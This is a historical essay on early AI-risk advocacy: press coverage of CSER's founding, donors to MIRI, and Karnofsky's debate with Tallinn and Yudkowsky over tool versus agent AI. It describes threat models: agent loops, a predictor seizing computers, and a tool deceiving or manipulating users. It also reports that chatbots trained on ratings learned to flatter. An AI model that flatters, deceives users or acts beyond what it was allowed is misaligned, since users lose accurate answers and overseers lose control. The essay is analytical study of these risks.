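The main competitor to Barrat's book was Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012). *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Berke, 2016) reviewed the two together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Kurzweil argued that the outer layer of the brain consists of many similar units that recognise patterns, and that programmers could reproduce them in software. He hardly considered whether the result might destroy its makers. Barrat concentrated on who would build AI and what could go wrong, so Berke thought the two books corrected each other. She criticised all three authors for neglecting earlier technologies, such as nuclear weapons, for which cooperation and safeguards had so far prevented the worst predicted outcomes.

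Smaller books also appeared, including *Singularity Rising* (2012) by the economist James Miller. MIRI published two short introductions, Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) and *Smarter Than Us* (2014) by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) included arguments on both sides but was unlikely to reach a wide public. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Futures*, classed Barrat's book as journalism and judged Bostrom's clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it.

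Barrat became more worried over the following years. In his 2017 interview he recalled an informal poll of AI builders whose average date for AGI was 2045, but said that progress in neural networks had led him to expect it in about 2030, or possibly as early as 2025. Goertzel had told him while he was writing the book that AI needed a technical breakthrough, and deep learning now seemed to Barrat to be it. In a new preface to the 2023 second edition, he welcomed the many researchers who had come to share his view but wrote that he was frightened.

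Barrat's next book on the subject, *The intelligence explosion* (Barrat, 2025), came out on 16 September 2025, the same day as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has three chapters on the intelligence explosion and one called "Generative AI on trial", and it covers bias and propaganda from existing systems as well as extinction. The Publishers Weekly review, *The Intelligence Explosion*, called the book a "bleak survey". In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat called for clear standards and precautions in AI development.

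## How did newspapers report the risk in 2012 and 2013?

Newspapers around the world reported the danger of superintelligence in November 2012, almost a year before Barrat's book came out, because Cambridge University had announced plans for a centre to study it along with other threats to human survival. Most reporters quoted the centre's founders fairly, and most also referred to a film, usually *The Terminator*. The subject got far more attention than usual because the founders were eminent. There is less evidence that the images from films put researchers off.

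### The announcement

The idea for the centre came from a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and donated money for work on AI risk. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone in the software business who worried about it so much.

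Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who had warned that humanity could wipe itself out by 2100. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reports that the three agreed to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) when Tallinn came to Cambridge to lecture. Tallinn and Price worried most about AI, and Rees about biotechnology. "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know," Rees told WNYC Studios, an American radio producer.

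The University of Cambridge publicised the plan on 25 November 2012. Its statement listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as risks, but was almost entirely about AI. Price expected intelligence to escape "the constraints of biology" "this century or next". He and Tallinn argued that the brain proves matter can think in a space the size of a skull, so it would be irresponsible to assume that computers would never become complex enough to do the same. The critical point might come when computers could write programs as well as people can. The machines would not have to be hostile to endanger people. Price said gorillas are dying out because people control the environment to suit themselves.

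The founders gave no probability of disaster, and their date range extended to 2200. Price said nobody could predict such an event with certainty, "but that's the point!"

### What the reporters kept and dropped

*Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), an Associated Press story, was fair to Price. It quoted him on machines that "are not malicious" but "whose interests don't include us", and as saying that nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arise. But it left out biotechnology and climate change, so readers would have thought the centre was mainly about clever computers. *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012), in the *Independent*, used much the same quotations and left out the same topics.

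The BBC kept more of the list but changed the tone. BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of the Terminator at the top and named four fields of research in one sentence, without returning to them. It also reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about "a potential robot uprising". The BBC added the uprising to a remark by Price, who in the Associated Press version called it dangerous to dismiss the concerns because their seriousness and timing were unknown.

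Other outlets copied the BBC. Waibel's *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012), on Robohub, a website run by roboticists, repeated the line about dismissing an uprising and used another Terminator picture. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) called the BBC's four fields the "four greatest threats" to humanity. They were artificial life, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change, so the list omitted AI even though the story was about the threat from AI. A different list of four, which included AI, circulated with the label "Terminator studies", as in Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*.

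The technology press joked about the risk. TechRadar's *Super brains to guard against robot apocalypse* told readers that "this isn't a joke" and mentioned tin-foil hats. It also misreported Price's two-century range for the arrival of non-biological intelligence as a chance that AI would "annihilate us all" within that time. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots taking* (2012) said the centre would study robots taking over the world, "believe it or not". Millman's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, on the trade site ITPro, was more faithful, with long and accurate quotations despite its jokey headline.

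| Report | Dangers named besides AI | Machines indifferent rather than hostile? | Uncertainty admitted | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change | Yes | Whether it will happen | *2001* |
| Hui, Associated Press | None | Yes | Seriousness and timing | *2001* |
| Legge, *Independent* | None | Yes | Seriousness and timing | *2001*, *I, Robot* |
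| BBC News | Biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology, climate change | Yes | Seriousness | *The Terminator* |
| Fox News | Climate change, nuclear war, biotechnology | Yes | None, though Rees calls such events improbable | *The Terminator* |
| TechRadar | None | No | Whether it will happen | *2001* |
| The Next Web | Biotechnology, artificial life, climate change | No | Seriousness | *The Terminator* |
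| Millman, ITPro | None | Yes | Whether it will happen | *The Terminator* |

Four of these seven news reports dropped every danger except AI. The university had written mostly about AI, so reporters were exaggerating an existing emphasis. Five reports kept Price's point about indifferent machines. Most also kept his admissions of uncertainty in some form, but only the Associated Press and the *Independent* kept his plain statement that nobody knew the time scale. None repeated the argument from the brain, which was the founders' main reason for thinking that such machines were possible.

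Some reports with joking headlines were at least as good as those with serious ones. The Register, a British technology site, put "RISE of the MACHINES" in its headline but listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change, nuclear war and AI, a fuller list than the Associated Press gave. The news agency UPI based its story on The Register's and gave it a plain headline, *Study of risks to humankind proposed* (2012). Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), in *New Scientist*, listed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, laboratory plagues and climate change.

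### What the Terminator added

A reader of LessWrong went through the 16 news stories linked in a post on the site, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only the *New Scientist* story had neither a *Terminator* picture nor a reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. The 16 were not a random sample of the 119 news sources Google found, but they included stories from the BBC and other large outlets.

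The comparison with Skynet, which becomes self-aware and fights people, suggested that the machines would be hostile. Price had warned of machines that harm people while using resources for something else. He and Tallinn had written that intelligent machines would probably not be hostile, since hostility is "an animal emotion", and might care about people as much as people care about bugs on a windscreen. Reason's *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords* quotes that passage at length, under a headline that suggests the opposite. The comparison with the film also made the danger look like a war with robots, which people might win, rather than an accident caused by a badly chosen goal.

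The university's statement made the connection with films easy, because it began with I. J. Good and mentioned that he had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, which features the computer HAL. A project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, commenting on the LessWrong post, described the publicity as a deliberate "media splash" for a centre that had not yet hired anybody. Rees told WNYC Studios, whose broadcast had opened with a clip from *The Terminator*, that pictures of film robots gave the subject "all the ingredients of a good story". He also thought that the risks journalists found most appealing might be the least probable, and that academics were needed to work out which ones were serious.

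Another LessWrong commenter didn't mind the films and saw them as a first step toward the subject. He said that his own conversations tended to start with the Terminator and move on through drones and Skynet to general AI and Friendly AI, and people could stop wherever they felt comfortable. But most readers of a newspaper story never get the rest of that conversation.

### Price's case for studying an uncertain danger

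Price wanted to change the subject's reputation. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees in 2012 that some of the proposed topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project was important because this impression might be keeping people from studying serious risks. They decided to use the standing of Cambridge and of their supporters as a "reputational counterweight". Price later described a trap in which scientists avoid a disreputable subject for fear of losing their own reputations, and nobody listens to the people already working on it, however good their evidence.

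Price's main example of the trap was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy near room temperature. The example is awkward because a bad reputation is often deserved. Price and his colleagues acknowledged in a grant application that many more fringe proposals had failed than had been vindicated. They argued that science normally sorts good proposals from bad ones in the end, but that with an extreme risk the delay could be disastrous.

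He made the case to the public in a *New York Times* essay in January 2013, which mentions no films. He argued that biological accidents, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy available to the brain, determined the level and shape of human intelligence, and that this intelligence accounts for people's success. He also argued that technology will probably allow people to get round the biological limits, by changing their own minds or by building machines of comparable ability.

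The third is the one that most people dispute, and Price answered several objections to it:

- To those who said that nobody knows what intelligence is, he replied that what matters is what it does. People control their environment better than other species, and a machine might control it better still.
- Some thought that computers would always lack something human, such as an appreciation of the sublime. A furniture factory that seized the resources people live on would not need to appreciate the sublime.
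- He asked those who expected AI to stall where it would stop. If a machine could do what a fish does, or an early mammal, what did biology do next that no machine could copy?

The last reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't say when AI might arrive, which could take 500 years even if it is possible in principle. Price accepted that the task might be beyond people for the foreseeable future, but asked readers whether they would bet their grandchildren on that. He had seen no strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi. But he also saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through in reasonable shape, which he thought was enough to justify concern. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even though a crash is unlikely and the belt occasionally makes things worse.

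*The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reports that Tallinn said in his Cambridge lecture that the threat deserved attention because its probability was unknown but above zero. Uncertainty alone does not justify that conclusion, because the expected loss depends on the size of the probability. If the chance of losing all seven billion people then alive was one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 700,000 lives, and a centre that cut the risk by a hundredth would save 7,000 on average. At one in ten billion, which is also above zero, the expected loss would be less than one life. Price's three propositions matter because they give reasons to think that the chance is not negligible. They support his modest request for "a little of our intellectual resources".

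Ten years later, Price (2023) turned the principle into a slogan in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to an editorial in *Nature* that had called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering". Anybody can imagine a catastrophe, so people who apply the principle need a way to choose which ones to study, and Price advised listening to experts. He could cite Stuart Russell and other leading AI scientists by 2023, but in 2013 he had mainly Tallinn, a programmer, and most AI researchers who spoke publicly were dismissive. His argument for a small research centre was reasonable in 2013, but it became much stronger when more experts agreed with him.

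### Did the coverage help or hurt?

The founders' standing attracted attention. The LessWrong post noted that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute did not often get this kind of coverage, though they had worked on the subject for years and the new centre had published nothing. Even The Next Web's joking article mentioned the "respectable lineup of advisors" and the Cambridge name. Rees said he was amazed by how positive the response to one newspaper article had been.

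It is less certain whether the attention led to respect. Price told Hebden in 2015 that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". He had chosen eminent advisers, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of flakiness. But he was judging his own project, and in the meantime Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* and Hawking and Elon Musk had issued public warnings. Nobody has separated the centre's influence from theirs. The centre's fame did not bring in money quickly either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director, said that people wrongly assumed a university would fund a centre because famous names were attached. Its first three postdoctoral researchers were due to be in place only by the summer of 2015.

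As for harm, there is good evidence that some readers treated the story as fiction. After reading the BBC's report, Steven Hill, a columnist in the Canadian town of Squamish, wrote in *Robot uprising to be studied* that three of the four dangers were perfectly reasonable, but wondered whether the fourth, AI, was science fiction, paranoia or worse. Programmers and other technical readers responded similarly under Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*. One called AI the least likely of the four threats to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist", and another pointed out that *The Terminator* was just a movie. Yet one of the highest-rated comments explained the real problem well, describing an AI rewarded for seeing people smile that might get rid of the people and keep photographs of them, because the photographs smile more consistently.

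These were not AI researchers, and the evidence about researchers is thin. In his comments on Müller and Bostrom's poll, Stephen Muggleton blamed books and films for the fear of AI but did not mention Cambridge. William Uther's remark to Kruel about "Terminator" machines suggests that researchers could think of the film without the BBC prompting them. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineering professor, called it reasonable to worry that robots might outstrip people and design better robots. He also thought it "highly ambitious" to expect anything near human creative intelligence within 50 years, which now looks much too cautious.

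In interviews published as the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a different worry about the films. He said that concentrating on HAL or the Terminator could limit people to a few scenarios, and perhaps not the most realistic ones. This is plausible, but nobody measured researchers' opinions before and after the coverage. The closest comparison is Price's essay, which made the case without robots. A LessWrong reader who read the comments on it still complained, in *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, that they all missed the point.

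## Why did some donors pay for work on the risk while others refused?

Before 2014, much of the Singularity Institute's income came from a few wealthy technologists, above all the investor Peter Thiel, and the rest came from many smaller donors. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities where donations do the most good, declined to recommend the institute. GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), published his reasons on LessWrong in May 2012. He thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, but he rejected the institute's plan for dealing with AI, doubted that it was fit for the job, and did not accept that a tiny chance of saving humanity justifies a donation. By 2016 he had changed his mind about much of this. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, has since given the institute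 more than any other donor the institute names.

### Who paid

The sums were small. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of the charity's tax filings, records contributions of about $3.8 million over four years:

| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |

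Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, helped start the Singularity Summit in 2006. He gave the institute $125,000 in 2007, and two other men gave $198,000 between them, according to *SIAI* (2011), a study of its tax filings by a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff, who told him they had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. On those figures, Thiel provided between 36 and 50 per cent of the institute's income that year.

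Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre, was the other notable large donor. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists him at $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation at $1,627,000. These are lifetime totals, so they do not show how much Tallinn gave before 2014. The list counts 4,813 contributors but names only those who gave $5,000 or more.

A donor worried about AI had few places to send money. In a published conversation, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn said he knew of two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted.

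Tallinn had looked for a reason not to give. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, and had found nobody. The test was sensible but limited, because Tallinn also reported that the AI developers he met were often unaware of the problem.

Thiel's motives are less clear. Karnofsky found no public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's views, and after watching him speak at the Summit, he had the impression that Thiel disagreed with them. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be surprising if he expected AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought Thiel might be paying for the Summit, or for ambitious technology, so the donations are weak evidence that Thiel accepted the warning.

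The LessWrong reader who studied the tax filings had expected to find a loss-making charity with many small donors. The filings showed that it relied heavily on a few large donors, but also that it spent carefully and that its conference had begun to turn a profit. The reader decided to donate, once the household had agreed on a sum. Tax filings can't show whether a charity's research makes anyone safer, and *SIAI* suggested asking GiveWell for advice on finding out more.

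### What GiveWell thought of the subject

GiveWell was known for recommending charities that worked in poor countries and whose results it could measure. Its followers kept asking about the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky first answered them in a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off any discussion of them. But he did not think donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

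He went further in the interview of February 2011 and told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly superintelligence was an existential risk, but doubted that their particular work would help. The staff said they had no immediate plans for using more money, although a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. This made it hard for GiveWell to urge new donors to support the organisation.

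Karnofsky's 2012 post judged the charity separately from the cause. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund reserved for it and wait for better organisations to appear. He argued that being the only group working on an important problem is not in itself a reason for a group to receive support. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

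### Would a Friendly machine be safe?

Karnofsky's first objection was to the institute's ultimate aim. He imagined that it had designed a superintelligence with a Friendly goal, written an apparently airtight argument for its safety, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people to check it. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on and let it reshape the world.

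Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He relied partly on a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving that their schemes are secure, and they still discover that a proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. A proof of friendliness could fail in the same ways. The programmers might also capture their own values perfectly and find that those values led to a terrible outcome, or give the machine the right goal and a faulty model of the world. By the institute's own account, even a small error could be fatal. Karnofsky's underlying intuition was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

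Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and added several more ways it could go wrong. But he argued that a superintelligence built without any such effort would almost certainly be unfriendly, so a poor chance was better than none. This is right, since even cutting the chance of disaster from 99 per cent to 90 through careful design would be worth a great deal. Karnofsky's estimate therefore counts against the work only if there is a safer way to build the machine, and he thought there was one.

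### The tool and the agent

He thought AI would be safer if it were built like Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program plans routes far better than the driver does, but it isn't built to make anyone take them, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

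Karnofsky called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent. He described each as a program with two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | From the existing data D, work out which action A gives the highest value of P | Show the user A, its likely consequences and other actions that score well |
| Agent | The same calculation | Carry out A |

Suppose D is a road map with current traffic and P is the speed of the journey. Three routes take 50, 42 and 40 minutes, so both programs pick the 40-minute route. The tool shows all three, so a driver who knows that the fastest one passes a school at closing time can choose the 42-minute route instead. The agent drives the 40-minute route without offering that choice.

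The calculation in step 1 could be superhuman in both cases. But nothing in the tool's instructions tells it to bring about a high value of P in the world. It computes which action would do so and prints the result. Karnofsky therefore thought it a mistake to describe a tool as wanting anything, and saw no reason to expect its reports to be deceptive. They might still be wrong, if the program misunderstood a question. He distinguished this from an "oracle" of the kind that the institute had discussed, an AI with goals of its own that people lock in a box and question. (Oren Etzioni, a sceptic among AI researchers, later made a related claim, that intelligence is not autonomy.)

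He also thought people should expect tools rather than agents. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily do so. Watson, for instance, could display its best answers and their scores without speaking any of them on *Jeopardy!* A general-purpose tool might help people solve the problem of Friendly AI, which would make the institute's earlier theorising superfluous. Yet the institute's writings took agents for granted. Omohundro, in his paper on AI drives, defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, which assumed the point in dispute. Karnofsky concluded that any effect the institute had on the risk of extinction would be to increase it, by encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind of machine.

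### Tallinn's side of the argument

Karnofsky and Tallinn had already argued about this in a May 2011 phone call, which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also joined, and then in six weeks of emails. Tallinn put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill people like himself and Karnofsky in double digits. He said this made him see himself as a patient looking for a cure, and he felt he was trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or a very different one, and that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

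Tallinn thought AGI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find that unreasonable. But Karnofsky expected useful narrow systems to come first and make the institute's work obsolete. He compared that work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

In one email he wrote out his tool as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best. He asked Tallinn which part was dangerous.

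Tallinn worried that a machine asked to make an extremely hard prediction might take over more and more computers to do it, and he wanted to know what would prevent that. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is an ordinary calculation on fixed data, and that people too can imagine an action without performing it.

Tallinn's better argument was that it would be trivial to wrap the program in a "main loop" that asked for the best action, carried it out and asked again. He imagined a loop that kept asking for the best data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that adding the loop would probably be easy, but he doubted that people would do it before they were sure it was safe. He wrote that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was more afraid that a greedy owner would use the program's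 advice to take over the world, and he did not think research on friendliness would stop such a person.

Tallinn also expected competition to gradually erase the distinction. If several groups had such machines, each would want its machine to spend less time waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but did not consider it very relevant, because the first reckless owner to switch a machine on would probably win anyway.

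Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as three conditions: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make an AGI of another kind. He thought Karnofsky was at least 99 per cent sure that all three would hold, and put his own figure below 10 per cent because there were "too many ANDs". Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. The arithmetic supports Tallinn's doubt. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, each needs a chance of about 99.7 per cent.

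### What Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied

By September 2012 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had both replied to the post publicly. Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky warmly for the criticism and focused on tool AI. He thought tool AI would still require his specialism, because a tool would work internally much like an agent. Both would need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some representation of what the user wanted, and errors in any of these could be disastrous.

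He also thought Karnofsky had given too little attention to the step where the program reports its answer. Anyone can read a route off a map, but a full explanation of one of Deep Blue's chess moves would be a tree of billions of positions. A superhuman tool might recommend, as a cure for cancer, a DNA sequence that no biologist could check. It would have to choose what to tell people, so it would need some standard for what makes a good explanation.

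A LessWrong commenter imagined a machine judged by whether its user ends up with accurate beliefs and gets rid of a problem cheaply. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it truthfully answers that death is certain and close. The patient then commits suicide, which meets the standard because the answer was true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the machine is instead judged by whether the user likes the outcome, it may do better by lying.

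This exposes a gap in the two-step description, because "show the user" is much more complicated than it sounds. But it does not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, since a person who receives a bad plan has at least a chance to notice. Yudkowsky said in the discussion that he did not completely deny a difference in safety.

Yudkowsky also denied that software by nature only gives advice. Computers move data around in memory, and cars adjust their fuel mixture, without waiting for a person's approval. He argued that people notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the far larger number that don't. He also denied that tool AI was an obvious idea that the institute had negligently ignored. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had all considered how to make AI safe without proposing it, as had Russell and Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook.

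On incentives, Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. A systems administrator who joined the discussion knew this temptation from daily work, where people first use a script to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He wrote that anyone who rushed to launch an agent to gain power would be ignoring common sense about safety and would be unlikely to consult a theory of friendliness. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply is fair if only reckless people build agents.

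He also objected that the institute's picture of the future required too many specific things to happen. He thought narrow systems might transform the world before AGI arrived, or "friendly" might turn out to be part of what programmers meant by "intelligent". He gave the example of Siri, whose makers could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted experts who could work out which research would matter as AI developed, and was not betting on a single design or a sudden leap to superintelligence.

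### Was the institute fit for the task?

Even a donor who accepted the warning had to ask whether this charity could do anything about it. Karnofsky saw little evidence that it could. He wrote that it had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself, for instance by inventing something commercially useful. The staff had told him in 2011 that they were wary of publishing inventions, because knowledge that helped people build AGI might bring the danger closer. This caution was consistent with their beliefs, but it left outsiders very little to judge them by.

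Karnofsky disliked the institute's apparent belief that its people were unusually rational, which he thought made it too easy for them to dismiss critics. He also saw a mismatch between its aim of developing the theory of Friendly AI and its work, which seemed to be mostly blog posts, training in rationality and books for the public. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to 22 per cent of that year's budget, troubled him too.

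Muehlhauser accepted much of this. Two former employees had taken the money, and the institute had won judgments against both but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three members of staff now checked the accounts regularly. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked for their advice.

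Karnofsky thought withholding donations would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving, partly because it would push the staff to improve. Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute was easier than starting again, and that reform required money. Donors seem to have agreed with Muehlhauser, or not to have cared about the dispute. According to ProPublica, contributions rose by 51 per cent in 2012 and by another 32 per cent in 2013, though nobody knows how much the institute would have raised without the criticism.

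### Is a tiny chance enough?

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that these weaknesses didn't matter, because even a minute chance of saving humanity made it the best charity in the world. He called this a case of "Pascal's Mugging", a term that came from the institute. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. However unlikely you think the promise is, the stranger can name a benefit large enough to outweigh the low probability.

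In the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, he said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, an expected loss of one life, if he had high confidence in the numbers. But he had no idea what the probability was for the institute. He suspected that people refused to give a lower estimate only because the human mind struggles with numbers that small.

Nick Beckstead answered him by comparing such donations to voting. A single vote in some American swing states has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting there a Pascal's mugging. A donor with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would reduce it by one in a billion on average, which saves an average of seven lives in a population of seven billion. Beckstead thought a lifetime of good donations could plausibly achieve this, though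 he could not show it. He added that ignoring the risk is also a choice, and a harmful one if the probability is higher than it seems.

That last point is good and also applies to Price's argument for the Cambridge centre. But the supporters' argument still fails, because a donor needs some reason to think that this charity reduces the risk instead of having no effect on it or raising it. The institute agreed with its critic on this. Its staff told Karnofsky in 2011, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Muehlhauser held that the chance of making a large difference was not tiny.

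### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In October 2013, Karnofsky was still asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what each of their staff was doing, according to a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2013). Three years later, his *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, described how his views had changed.

The tool argument had mattered less to him than the institute's lack of support. He had assumed that any important subject has its experts, and that if the experts on AI did not endorse the institute, they must have strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. The difference between tools and agents was his best guess at those counterarguments.

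In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found that it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his tool argument. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

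Machine learning was also changing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions, looked like a quicker way to build effective agents than effective tools. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers, whereas Karnofsky had pictured a tool whose reasoning anyone could inspect. In 2012 he had considered both developments possible but unlikely.

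His account is persuasive because he states what he had predicted and what happened instead. Its weakness is that much of his evidence about researchers came through friends, and the lack of a rebuttal is no stronger evidence here than it was on Tallinn's tour of the Bay Area. McCluskey knew critics who had thought about the argument and rejected a step in it. Still, the Asilomar panel had reached a confident conclusion in 2009 with almost no published reasoning, as one would expect if nobody in the field had the job of thinking about the question. Karnofsky later made the same point, saying that no academic discipline specialized in the risk and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

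He wrote that new observations had changed his mind. He did not believe he had been foolish, and he said he would not necessarily call a reader unreasonable for still holding his old view. He also did not withdraw his criticisms of MIRI, which had since addressed some of them.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy joined Elon Musk in funding research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn had co-founded, and later supported the charity's general work with grants of $100,000 to $250,000. By April 2026 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $15,925,143, nearly ten times as much as either Tallinn or the Thiel Foundation had.

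MIRI continued to depend on a few large gifts. According to its *Transparency and Financials*, contributions reached $25.8 million in 2021, when it received money from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. In 2024 they fell to $595,907, less than in 2011. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports a recovery, with $1.8 million from individuals and $1.6 million from one fund that had promised to match their gifts.

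### The tool argument in 2026

Karnofsky was right that the first widely used general-purpose AI systems would give people answers and leave them to decide what to do with them. Those systems were chatbots. He was also right that predictions can be made without side effects. A language model calculates its reply on the hardware it is given and does not take over other computers to finish the calculation, which Tallinn had feared a powerful predictor might do.

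Karnofsky was wrong about how long people would have AI only suggest actions. By December 2026, companies widely run the leading models as agents, using something very like Tallinn's main loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or searching the web. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which proposes the next one. Karnofsky had observed that a programmer can replace "carry out A" with "show the user A", but the reverse change is just as easy.

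Ordinary businesses built agents without any reckless bid for power, because a program that waits for approval at every step saves its user less work, much as Tallinn and Muehlhauser had expected. Companies have even connected route planners to cars, which now carry paying passengers without a driver.

Yudkowsky's doubts about the reporting step have also held up. Karnofsky's tool lists its options with their scores, but a neural network contains no such list for people to read. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is more text from the same network and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Developers trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and because people tend to rate agreement highly, the chatbots learned to flatter. Flattery is much less serious than talking a patient into suicide for the sake of efficiency, but it is the same kind of fault,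 and it arose in a system that only produces text.

The distinction between tools and agents is still useful. Many agents ask for permission before they delete files or spend money, which puts a person back in charge of the most important actions. But users can often switch these requests off, and may want to because approving hundreds of them is tedious. Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default, but in practice an AI system stays a tool only while someone insists on it.

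## What reasons did sceptical researchers give, and were they good ones?

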